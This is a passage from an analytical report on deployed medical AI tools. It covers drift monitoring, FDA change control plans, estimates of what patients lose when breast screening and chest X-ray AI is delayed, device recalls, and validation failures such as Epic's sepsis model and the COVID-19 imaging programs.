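If the share of patients with a missing blood test rises from 5% to 15%, the index is 0.1 × ln(3) for the missing results plus −0.1 × ln(0.85 ÷ 0.95) for the rest, which comes to 0.12. Al-Horani and Tadesse would investigate above 0.1 and retrain above 0.2. The index for this hospital would exceed 0.2 if the missing share reached 20%. Retraining on this signal alone seems hasty, because the Canadian chest X-ray model described earlier kept its AUROC when COVID-19 arrived, although the images had clearly changed.

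### How many hospitals check their tools

In a 2024 national survey of American hospitals, 71% used prediction tools built into their patient records (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*). Of those users, 79% said they evaluated or monitored tools after installation, and 58% said they did so for all or most of them. Another 18% did not know. This means about 41% of all hospitals had such tools and said they checked all or most of them.

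Useful monitoring is probably less common than reported. Only about half of the hospitals answered, and a single evaluation soon after installation would count the same as a monthly check. The survey also covered billing and scheduling tools. No results from a later round of the survey seem to be public yet.

Responsibility for evaluating deployed tools is often shared among several groups. Three-quarters of the hospitals named more than one group as accountable, and a quarter named four. IT staff were named least often, at 41%, although they are probably the best placed to spot missing or late data.

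The evidence for imaging is older and less encouraging. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025), about a quarter of hospitals used FDA-cleared imaging AI in 2022, but they did little comprehensive piloting or monitoring of it.

Regulators expect makers to monitor too. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international group of device regulators, tells makers to plan for drift and poor version control. It also names a newer risk, that a device containing another company's general-purpose model can get worse when that company changes the model. Finding a fault's cause takes both the maker and the hospital, because the maker usually can't see patients' outcomes and the hospital can't inspect the model. Neither has much reason to investigate until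 the other reports a problem.

### Few makers have reported retraining

*Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) traced updates to 416 AI devices through FDA documents up to July 2023. Makers had updated 101 of them at least once, a median of 17 months after the previous authorisation. The most common type of update added a new task, such as finding fractures in the ankle as well as the wrist. Only six devices (1.4%) were reported to have been retrained on new data.

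That count is now out of date, and it was probably too low even then, because the makers of another 22 devices reported a change to the model without saying what it was, and updates that needed no new application do not appear in these documents. Nobody seems to have repeated the count since. More recent clearances show that makers do change their models, but not how often they retrain them.

Wu and colleagues then tested what retraining might achieve, using X-rays of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) from three US hospitals. They trained a model at each hospital and tested it at the other two, where its AUROC fell by up to 0.18. Their table implies a slightly larger maximum, since the model from the National Institutes of Health in Maryland scored 0.848 there and 0.645 in Boston. Retraining that model on 5,000 Boston X-rays raised its Boston score to 0.883. The losses came from moving models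 between hospitals, so they don't measure how performance declines as a model ages.

### Change control plans

An American maker that significantly changes a cleared tool normally has to apply to the FDA again. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the law now exempts changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the agency approves together with the device.

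The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out a three-part plan in which the maker describes each planned change, explains how it will collect data, retrain and test, and assesses the benefits and risks. The FDA issued the current version in August 2025.

One of the agency's invented examples is a program that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the maker to retrain it to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original. A new version that meets those conditions can go straight to hospitals. If the retrained program turns out to also predict instability before it starts, the maker can't advertise that ability without a new application, because the plan contained no test for it.

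Another example is skin lesion software cleared for use with one camera.

| Change to the skin lesion software | Allowed under the plan? |
|---|---|
| Use on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specification | Yes |
| Use with a heat-sensing camera | No |
| A version for patients to use themselves | No |

A maker also has to apply again if it makes a planned change in an unplanned way, for instance by using a different reference standard. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes that if a new version fails its tests, the guidance recommends that the maker record the failure and not release that version.

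*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the maker of Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring, retrained it under a plan that the FDA had approved with the original device. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the old one, on patients whose data had not been used in training. It also had to do no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients.

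Most AI-enabled devices still have no predetermined change control plan (PCCP), but the counts differ. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports the findings of *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026).

| Devices authorised | With a plan | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | 43 of 794 (5.4%) | Dabek and colleagues |
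| 2024 | 28 of 168 (16.7%) | *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* |
| April–June 2026 | 12 of 86 (14.0%) | Innolitics |

The first two rows can't both be right. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* lists 22 radiology devices with plans from 2025 alone. Adding the 28 from 2024 gives 50, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years. The FDA's records may partly explain the discrepancy, since its database and device summaries conflicted for 9 of the 34 radiology devices in that review. The share in 2026 is probably around one in seven.

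The time a plan saves depends on the alternative. If retraining and testing take 12 weeks and installation takes eight, a repair takes about 44 weeks with a Traditional 510(k), 24 with a Special 510(k) and 20 under a plan. A maker whose change qualifies for the Special route saves only about a month with a plan, which may help explain why so few makers use one. A plan also does not help anyone notice the fault. The public summaries of the 34 radiology devices did not mention continuous monitoring or give the level of drift that would lead the maker to retrain.

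The EU's AI Act contains a similar exception. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, a substantial change will require a new assessment unless the maker defined it in advance, but the law doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be.

### Should models stay locked?

When a model is locked, testers have measured the exact version in use, any trial evidence applies to it, and radiologists learn which mistakes to expect from it. Retraining loses some of these advantages. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* points out that tests of one trained version do not describe the next one. If each hospital also has its own version, faults become harder to trace.

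Retraining can also make a model worse at what it already does well. When Wu and colleagues retrained their pneumothorax models on another hospital's X-rays, AUROC rose by an average of 0.075 at the new hospital but fell by an average of 0.176 at the original one. The Maryland model that improved so much in Boston dropped from 0.835 to 0.691 on Maryland's X-rays. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting, and Al-Horani and Tadesse warn that it could leave an imaging tool unable to recognise rare tumours.

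The experiment makes retraining look more dangerous than it needs to be, because Wu and colleagues retrained only on images from the new hospital. Mixing in the old images would probably have limited the drop in performance. A good plan would also require the maker to test the new version on the old hospital's X-rays, which would have revealed the drop before any patient was affected.

*Data over dialogue* (2025) also criticizes locking, arguing that approving only locked systems puts "a strong limit" on machine learning's potential benefits to patients. Kopanitsa's results support a simpler objection, that locking a model does not keep its accuracy constant. All four systems declined in AUROC and calibration even though nobody had altered them.

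How often a model should be retrained depends on how soon outcomes are known. Monthly retraining suited the admission models in Perth, but in breast screening it would put new versions into use faster than anyone could fully check them.

Recalibration is a cautious middle course in which staff leave the model unchanged and correct its output with a formula like the one for system A. That formula has only two numbers to estimate, is easy to undo, and would turn system A's 60% back into 48%. Recalibration can't repair a model that has become worse at ranking patients, so it would have done little for system D's falling AUROC. A tool like that needs a new version, which the hospital can run silently beside the old one for a few weeks, keeping the old one ready in case the new one does worse.

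## What do patients lose while a tool is delayed?

While a tool is delayed, patients lose whatever benefit it would have given them. If a tool finds more cancers, people screened before it arrives lose the chance of earlier treatment. If hospital staff can't act on its results any sooner, patients lose little or nothing. Few researchers have measured this loss directly, by comparing patients who got a tool early with similar patients who got it late. Most estimates combine a trial result with assumptions about how many hospitals would have used the tool and how long they went without it.

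The estimate is a product of five numbers:

loss = patients eligible per year × gain per patient × share of sites that would have used the tool × years of delay × share of the gain that survives the later steps in care

The last number is the hardest to estimate because it depends on appointments, staff and treatments that are separate from the tool.

### Breast screening

The NHS took 1.95 million screening mammograms in 2023–24, according to Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*. In MASAI, AI added 1.4 cancers found per 1,000 women. Suppose that half of the NHS screening centres would have used AI, roughly the share of trusts that now have the chest X-ray tools. One year of delay then costs

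1,950,000 × 0.0014 × 0.5 × 1 = 1,365 cancers

This counts every extra cancer as a loss, so the last number in the formula is 1. The table replaces that 1 with values based on stricter definitions of harm.

| What counts as a loss | Basis | Loss per year of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Any extra cancer found at screening | 1.4 per 1,000 women | 1,365 |
| Extra invasive cancers only | 53 of the 76 extra cancers in MASAI | About 950 |
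| Cancers that appear between screenings | 0.21 per 1,000 women | About 205 |
| Deaths, if they fall in step with detection | 29% on top of the 1,300 that British screening prevents each year | About 190 |
| Deaths, from Hill and Roadevin's model | 39 per 100,000 women over their years of screening | About 70 |

The other 23 extra cancers in MASAI were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some never would. The figure for cancers between screenings is very uncertain. Given the range that Gommers and colleagues reported, AI could have led to anywhere from 600 fewer such cancers a year to about 310 more.

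Experts disagree about how many of the extra cancers matter. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that they suggest a benefit rather than overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm), because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But harmless, slow-growing cancers also tend to be small and confined to the breast. The drop in cancers diagnosed between screenings is better evidence of benefit, but it was small.

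The first estimate of deaths assumes that the extra cancers AI finds are as dangerous as the ones radiologists already find. That probably overstates the benefit, since ordinary screening would have caught some of them at the next visit. Hill and Roadevin simulated 100,000 women from the age of 50. When one radiologist and AI replaced two radiologists, screening found 4,840 cancers instead of 4,621, and 1,506 women died of cancer instead of 1,545, a difference of 39. The NHS sends about 2.5 million invitations a year, and a woman gets about seven in her lifetime, so one year of screening is equivalent to lifetime screening for about 357,000 women. At 39 fewer deaths per 100,000, AI would prevent about 70 deaths among half of these women.

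Even 70 may give an exaggerated impression of the benefit. The same model gives a gain of 0.00019 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) per woman, where one QALY is a year in full health. That is 19 QALYs per 100,000 women, or about half a year of full health for each death avoided. The gain per death is small partly because economists discount future health, here by 3.5% a year, and these deaths lie decades ahead for a woman of 50. Some of the women would also have died of something else soon afterwards.

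The estimated gain per patient also depends on which study it comes from. Hill and Roadevin took theirs from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which AI replaced one of two radiologists and detection rose by only 4%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* lists this result alongside those from MASAI and a Korean study, and *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives figures from routine screening in Denmark and Germany.

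| Study | Cancers per 1,000 without AI | With AI | Extra cancers per year of delay at half of NHS centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden, randomised | 5.0 | 6.4 | 1,365 |
| Denmark, national programme | 7.0 | 8.2 | 1,170 |
| Germany, 463,094 women | 5.7 | 6.7 | 975 |
| Korea, one radiologist per mammogram | 5.0 | 5.7 | 670 |
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | 4% more with AI | | About 195, at MASAI's starting rate |

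The Korean figure is a poor guide for Britain, where two people read every mammogram. The review's pooled estimate for the three trials is 13% more cancers detected, with a range from 17% fewer to 55% more, but the review advises against using it because the trials asked different questions. MASAI's figure is the best one for a service that copies its way of working, but a service that only replaces one reader with software should expect a smaller increase.

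The loss of radiologists' time is more certain. Each year 1.95 million mammograms are read twice, which makes 3.9 million readings, and cutting these by 44% at half of the centres would save about 860,000. Hill and Roadevin put the staff cost at £25 per reading, so the saving would be about £21.5 million, against £5.8 million for the software and its upkeep. They also report a 29% shortfall of consultant radiologists in the UK, which could reach 39% by 2029. The hours saved would therefore probably go to patients who are now waiting for other scans.

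The total loss also depends on how long the delay lasts. EDITH's first results are unlikely before 2030, four years after MASAI's final report. Over four years, the readings add up to about 3.4 million. The 1,365 cancers a year can't simply be added up, because many of them are diagnoses that come up to three years late. A cancer that AI would have found in 2027, for example, may turn up at the woman's next ordinary screening in 2030. Some women will get AI in the meantime, since two of EDITH's three groups use it, but they will account for about 8% of the mammograms that the NHS takes over the three years of recruitment.

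### Chest X-rays: a faster report and the same diagnosis

In the LungIMPACT trial, the gain from using AI to prioritize chest X-rays largely disappeared between the X-ray report and the lung cancer diagnosis (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*). The trial ran at five English NHS trusts from July 2023 to December 2024, and the team analysed 93,326 chest X-rays that GPs had requested for 86,945 adults.

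The software, qXR from the Indian company Qure.ai, analysed every X-ray in the trial. The team randomised days rather than patients. On alert days, the software sent an alert to the reading list whenever it suspected an abnormality, so that a reader could take that X-ray first. On the other days it sent no alert, but the reader still saw its marks on opening the image. Because readers had the AI's marks on both kinds of day, the trial tested only the effect of moving suspicious X-rays up the queue.

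| Median time from X-ray | Alerts on | Alerts off |
|---|---|---|
| To the written report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To an urgent cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days |
| To a CT scan, all scans | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a CT scan, scans within 14 days only | 8 days | 8 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. The stage at which doctors found the cancers did not differ either. (The wait for a CT scan is longer than the wait for a diagnosis because most of the 13,347 scans were for patients without lung cancer, often for some unrelated reason months later.)

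The 13 hours saved were about 1% of 46 days. Even if every later step had moved forward by the same amount, patients would have had their diagnosis only half a day sooner. Woznitza and colleagues designed the trial to detect a gain of ten days. Their result rules out a gain close to that, but one of up to about a week is still possible.

Queues later in a patient's care can also cancel out all the time a tool saves. Suppose a hospital can do ten chest CT scans a day and 150 people are waiting, so that a new patient waits 15 days. If faster reports bring every referral in half a day earlier, five more people join the queue and the wait grows to 15.5 days. Each patient is scanned on the same date as before. Hospitals could scan patients with suspected cancer first, as many already do, but others would then wait longer.

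Actual waits are similar to those in the example. In April 2025 the median wait for a chest CT in England was 15 days, although the national standard is 72 hours from a suspicious X-ray. In the whole trial, only 172 scans took place on the day of the X-ray and 477 within 72 hours, split almost evenly between the two groups. In UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, says the bottleneck is everything that happens after reporting, not the reporting itself.

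An earlier trial by some of the same researchers supports this explanation. In Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues (2022), *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, radiographers read the X-ray at once and could send the patient straight to a CT scan that day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. This gain came from a change to the CT step and involved no AI, though its size is uncertain because the trial included only 49 cancers. Woznitza and colleagues chose not to require the same fast follow-up in LungIMPACT, because they would then have been testing the new pathway as well as the software.

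LungIMPACT's early results were more hopeful. AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing* reported a median time to CT of 27 days with alerts and 32 without, from 2,750 scans, and the team called the difference significant. The difference disappeared in the full data. Anyone who had put the interim five days into the formula would have concluded that the late start of the AI Diagnostic Fund had done real damage. Based on the final figures, lung cancer patients lost almost nothing when a trust went live nine months late with alerts alone. People did wait longer for their results, which still mattered somewhat, since patients in the study's focus groups wanted reports quickly.

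### The 53 cancers

Doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 558 people during the trial. For 53 of them, the software had marked the X-ray as abnormal but the written report described nothing wrong.

| Software | Report | Cancers | Median days to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 22 | 50 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 53 | 106 |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 |

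The 53 patients waited 68 days longer than those whose cancer both the reader and the software had flagged. This gap is far larger than any difference the alerts made. Some of these cancers may have been at an early stage when the software marked the X-ray. If the same share held for the 2.2 million chest X-rays that English GPs request each year, there would be about 1,250 such patients.

But earlier installation would not have given these patients an earlier diagnosis, because the software was already running and its marks were on the screen when the reader wrote the report. "Abnormal" also covers any of 29 findings, so the software may have marked an enlarged heart in a patient who had a tumour elsewhere. Woznitza and colleagues say they know of only a few cases in which review showed that the reader had definitely made an error. To help the rest, a hospital would need a rule for what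 happens when the software and the reader disagree.

Such a rule would create a lot of work if it covered every difference between the software's reading and the report. The two differed on 28,261 X-rays, 30% of the total. Expert readers reviewed 26,505 of these and decided that 4,994, or 19%, needed some action. (The article's summary gives 6,750, or 24%, but this counts the 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed as if they had needed action.) Most of the 4,994 were matters for the GP. The reviewers wanted a CT scan for suspected lung cancer in 672 cases, and 232 of those led to a cancer diagnosis, so a rule limited to the most suspicious differences could be worthwhile. It would still miss some cancers, since another 57 were diagnosed after X-rays that the reviewers thought needed no action.

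### What the AI Diagnostic Fund changed

The second phase of the Fund's evaluation, published in March 2026, looked at hospitals that were using the tools on patients. The evaluators told the Nuffield Trust that, where they could measure it, the tools had moved about 90% of the images with a high suspicion of cancer up the queue. Readers were more likely to finish those images within 24 hours than less urgent ones. Some trusts then followed up more patients than before and others fewer, and the evaluators could not tell why. Backlogs, staffing and local safety rules may all have contributed.

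Trusts without serious shortages of CT capacity had better results, which fits the LungIMPACT findings. The evaluators also suspected that departments that already read X-rays quickly have little to gain. If both are right, the tools help most in departments that are slow to read X-rays but can do CT scans promptly.

After the tools arrived, overall costs were lower and the gain in QALYs was negligible. The tools therefore count as cost-effective by the usual rules, but almost entirely because of the saving. That saving is uncertain because the evaluators compared each trust with the period just before its own launch, when other things were also changing, and because trusts reconstructed their installation costs afterwards, with notable gaps. At the trust whose supplier went bankrupt, patients lost whatever benefit they had been getting from the tool.

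The UK government's account is more favourable. In June 2026 it said that the tools help radiologists analyse scans in an average of four days, "compared to 8 days for the most complex cases previously". The first number seems to cover all scans and the second only the most complex. If two-thirds of scans took two days without the tools and the most complex third took eight, the average would already be four days. Two days is also the national median for X-rays that GPs request, and roughly what LungIMPACT measured without alerts. The government may have better data, but the published comparison can't show that reading time halved.

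The same announcement says the tools have given more than four million patients a faster diagnosis or all-clear. England takes over seven million chest X-rays a year and about a third now involve AI, so four million is probably close to the number of people whose X-rays the tools have analysed. Going by LungIMPACT's results, many of those people would have got their report a few hours sooner but their diagnosis no sooner.

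Patients benefit from a delay when the tool would have made their care worse. *Cost effectiveness of radiologist reading of chest CT scans* modelled the use of chest CT software, which the Fund also bought, in three groups of patients. For people with symptoms, radiologists working alone were cheaper and better for health. In lung screening, radiologists using AI were cheaper and better for health. The results depended on how many people had repeat scans for findings that were not cancer, and the evidence behind the model was thin, but they imply that delaying the same product could harm people in screening and benefit people with symptoms.

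### Roll-outs that start at different times

A staggered roll-out, like the stepped-wedge trials described earlier, could measure the harm of delay better than any of these calculations. The Fund's trusts went live over more than two years, which could have allowed such a trial, but nobody assigned the order at random, so the early trusts may simply have been better organised. The evaluators were also surprised by how poorly equipped many trusts were to measure the effect, and that their ability to do so seemed to have played no part in deciding which sites got the money.

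Two smaller British projects recorded faster care after introducing AI. Woznitza and colleagues describe a Scottish hospital where the average time to treatment for lung cancer fell from 58 days to 51, and an NHS trust where the wait from X-ray to CT fell from 6 days to 3.6. Both also reorganised the rest of the pathway. The Scottish hospital added a radiologist, administrative help and a member of staff to guide patients through, and the cost rose by £3.59 per X-ray. These projects are evidence that hospitals can shorten the wait, but nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to the software. A randomised study in Glasgow is now testing the effect of AI alerts on the time to CT.

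Early access to a diagnostic tool should matter most in emergency care. A stroke patient goes from scan to treatment within hours, with no appointment in between, so minutes saved at the scan are more likely to lead to earlier treatment. Computer Weekly reported on an evaluation of the NHS AI Lab in which a diagnostic tool for emergency care, used across one region, helped staff make urgent treatment decisions and saved more than £44 million across 150,000 patients, or about £290 each. That figure does not measure how many patients recovered better.

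### Who waits longest

In England, the trusts still without chest X-ray tools are mostly those outside the first round of the Fund. It is unclear whether their patients are poorer or sicker than average. Ramsay and colleagues reviewed 114 articles on AI in radiology from around the world and found gaps in the evidence, including on how AI affects inequalities. If the waiting trusts are short of CT capacity, their patients will gain less from the tools when they arrive.

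Wealthy countries differ too. Denmark and Germany already use AI in routine breast screening, while most British women will wait for EDITH.

Patients in poorer countries probably have the most to lose, because their current service is slower. In Thailand, patients waited up to ten weeks for a specialist's answer about an eye photograph, compared with the 13 hours at stake in LungIMPACT, so a same-day answer is worth much more there.

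Later steps in care also limit the gain in Thailand. The country has one retinal specialist for every 22,500 people with diabetes, so even if only 5% of those people needed treatment, each specialist would have more than 1,100 patients. Software can shorten the queue by keeping healthy people out of it, which the English X-ray alerts could not do, but it can't treat the rest.

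## Does waiting make patients safer?

Any estimate of what patients lose by waiting for a tool assumes the tool works as well as its tests suggested. Patients benefit from a delay if the tool would have misled their doctors and someone uses the time to find the fault. Some tools that quickly reached hospitals or journals turned out to be much worse than their developers had reported.

### What makers have tested before clearance

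*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covers all 903 AI devices the FDA had listed by the end of August 2024, using the agency's public records. For 505 devices (56%), the maker reported a clinical performance study, which tests how well a device does its task on patients or their stored records. For 218 (24%), the maker stated that there had been no such study, and for the other 180 the records had no statement either way.

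The 505 studies are hard to judge because the records omit the design of 259 of them. Of the rest, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective without randomisation, and 12 were randomised, or one randomised trial for every 75 devices. Not every device needs a randomised trial. Engineers can check a program that measures the size of a heart chamber against measurements made by hand, and a trial would add little. A program that flags worrying cases for doctors needs more than a check of its accuracy, because its value depends on what the doctors do next.

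Very few makers have tested whether their devices improve patients' health. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) linked 34 of the 1,357 devices authorised by December 2025 to a registered trial. In three of those trials, the main result was something patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. The count of three is probably too low, because the researchers found trials mainly through registration numbers in the FDA's summaries, which may omit trials that began after clearance, as MASAI did. But even ten times as many would cover only about 2% of devices.

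It is feasible to study whether AI tools improve patients' health. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes one project that reported fewer deaths. In another, heart attack patients were treated sooner but did not have significantly fewer heart problems over the following year. A maker that measured only time to treatment would have reported the second project as a success.

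### Recalls

In a recall, a maker corrects or withdraws a device already on sale. For software, the correction may be an update. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of them. Makers started 79 recalls (43%) within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all devices that came through the 510(k) route. By the end of the study, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

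These figures support more testing for some devices, but not a longer wait for all of them. Only 3.4% of the devices were recalled in their first year. If the FDA had held every device back for that year, it would have delayed about 28 devices that weren't recalled in that time for each one that was.

Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times higher for devices without reported clinical validation (plausible range 1.6 to 4.7). Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. Another explanation is that big companies sell scanners and other machines in large numbers, so more machines can break and more people notice the faults.

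A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), gives some support to that explanation. It used the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues, and 43 of them had a recall.

| Group | Devices | With a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| No clinical study | 218 | 7.8% |
| Records did not say | 180 | 7.2% |
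| Software alone | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

Recall rates differ more between software alone and software with hardware than between devices with and without a clinical study. After accounting for hardware and other features, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device had a 4.9% chance of being recalled within a year without a study and a 3.7% chance with one. Both estimates are very uncertain, and their ranges overlap almost completely. Clinical studies probably lower the risk, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

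The most common problem among the recalled devices concerned how people used them. Tests on stored cases can't reveal such problems, so waiting longer to test on more stored cases would not have prevented those recalls. Recall figures also leave out tools that perform badly but that no one has checked.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the patient record software that more than half of US hospitals and health systems use. In 2018 it released a program that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals began using it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the program on 38,455 stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Their 2021 article, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, reported an AUROC of 0.63.

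| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The program missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. The correct alerts often came too late to help because doctors had already started treatment. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics in time, so one alert in 38 was useful.

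Much of this is due to the program's training labels. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and timed its onset from when a clinician acted, such as by ordering antibiotics. The program therefore learned partly to detect when doctors suspected sepsis. Singh adds that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but did not use the definition of sepsis that matters to patients. Other hospitals got similar results overall. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a combined AUROC of 0.65, with large differences between sites.

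A short wait would have been enough to discover the problem. The Michigan hospital had about 240 sepsis cases a month, so it could have measured the share of missed cases to within about six percentage points by running the model silently for one month and taking a few more weeks to confirm the diagnoses. A hospital with a tenth as many cases would have needed most of a year to be as precise, or would have had to pool its data with nine hospitals of similar size.

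Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It was trained on a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can tune it to its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 stays at four US health systems while the old version ran silently on the same patients. The new version's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the cut-off set to catch 60% of sepsis patients, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That cut-off varied between sites from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied another's setting could have missed many more patients or raised many more alarms.

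Wong and colleagues found that hospitals were slow to replace the old version. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, 95 healthcare organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the old one. The researchers did not measure whether fewer patients died with the new version, but in this case the delay hurt patients by keeping a worse tool in use.

The early launch led staff at some hospitals to ignore alerts. In *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, Mirugwe (2026) notes that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic program's alerts in 2023. Mirugwe contrasts it with TREWS, a sepsis program that Johns Hopkins University developed with nurses and intensive care doctors. A study in several hospitals linked TREWS to fewer sepsis deaths, but it did not randomise patients, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

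### COVID-19 imaging models

In 2020 hundreds of teams rushed to write programs that diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays and CT scans. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, found 2,212 papers from January to early October, of which 415 were relevant and 61 described their methods well enough for a detailed review. The X-ray programs had reported accuracies of 88% to 99%, but Roberts and colleagues judged none of the programs in the 61 papers fit for clinical use.

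The flaws were basic. Several teams compared adults who had COVID-19 with children who did not, so a program could score well by telling adults from children. Many used public collections that anyone could add images to, with no way to confirm which patients had the disease. Forty-seven of the 61 had tested their program only on data from the same source as the training data. One team believed it had tested on outside images, but those images included the ones used to train its program.

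*Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) is a running review that was last updated in 2022. By then it covered 731 models or tests of models, though it had stopped updating its assessment of diagnostic models because swab tests had become widely available after the summer of 2020. Of the 606 that predicted who would catch the disease or how ill patients would become, 545 had a high risk of bias and 29 had a low risk. Hospitals could have used a few of those 29 after further checks. A 2026 review, *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Detecting COVID-19 Pneumonia on Chest Imaging*, reports that imaging programs for COVID-19 still often lose accuracy at hospitals that did not supply their training data.

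Hospitals that ignored the COVID-19 imaging programs in 2020 lost very little. But extra months alone would not have fixed a comparison between adults and children. In an epidemic, a tool can also lose most of its value while its developers collect better data. A team that had started again with proper data would probably have finished after swab tests had made its program much less useful.

### What happens in the meantime

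Patients still fall ill while developers test their programs. The case for speed is strongest for sepsis, where each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. If the delay itself causes the extra deaths, a program that brought treatment forward by three hours for 1,000 patients with a 10% risk of death would prevent about 11 deaths. The Epic program could not have provided much of that benefit because doctors were already treating most of the patients it caught.

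Another argument for speed is that doctors and patients don't wait for cleared tools. They can ask a general-purpose chatbot, which no regulator has cleared for diagnosis. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) reports that 81% of physicians in the American Medical Association's 2026 survey used AI. That figure covers any use, including software that writes up notes, so the share who ask for a diagnosis must be smaller. But asking is getting easier. OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare gained a connection to Epic's patient records in September 2026, according to *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026). Some hospitals also provide access themselves, such as Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Boston that gives its staff a secure connection to language models, according to MedCity News' *How Mass General Brigham Decides Which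 AI Tools Are Worth Scaling*.

The best summary of chatbots' diagnostic errors is a 2025 analysis of 83 studies, cited by Mirugwe, in which generative AI gave the right diagnosis 52.1% of the time, 15.8 percentage points below expert physicians. The studies varied widely, and most had a high risk of bias. They also tested older models, and current ones are much stronger, so the error rate in 2026 is probably lower. But most of the studies used prepared cases, and a patient at home may leave out an important symptom.

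Somebody with a rash or a puzzling blood result might well ask a chatbot if a diagnostic tool is delayed. A chatbot cannot replace the two radiologists who read a screening mammogram, so the delay to AI in mammography is unlikely to push women towards one. Many people would also use chatbots for convenience even if cleared tools arrived sooner. Patients' use of chatbots is therefore a weaker reason to clear narrow tools faster, and a stronger reason to test the chatbots that people already use.

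### Which waits produce information?

A delay can protect patients only if somebody learns something during it and can act on the result. The London team did this when it ran Google's breast screening software without using the results in patients' care and found that the cut-off was wrong. Nobody learns anything while a form waits for a committee's next meeting. The same is true of early use. Hundreds of hospitals ran Epic's first sepsis program, but most of what people learned came from the few that compared its alerts with patients' diagnoses.

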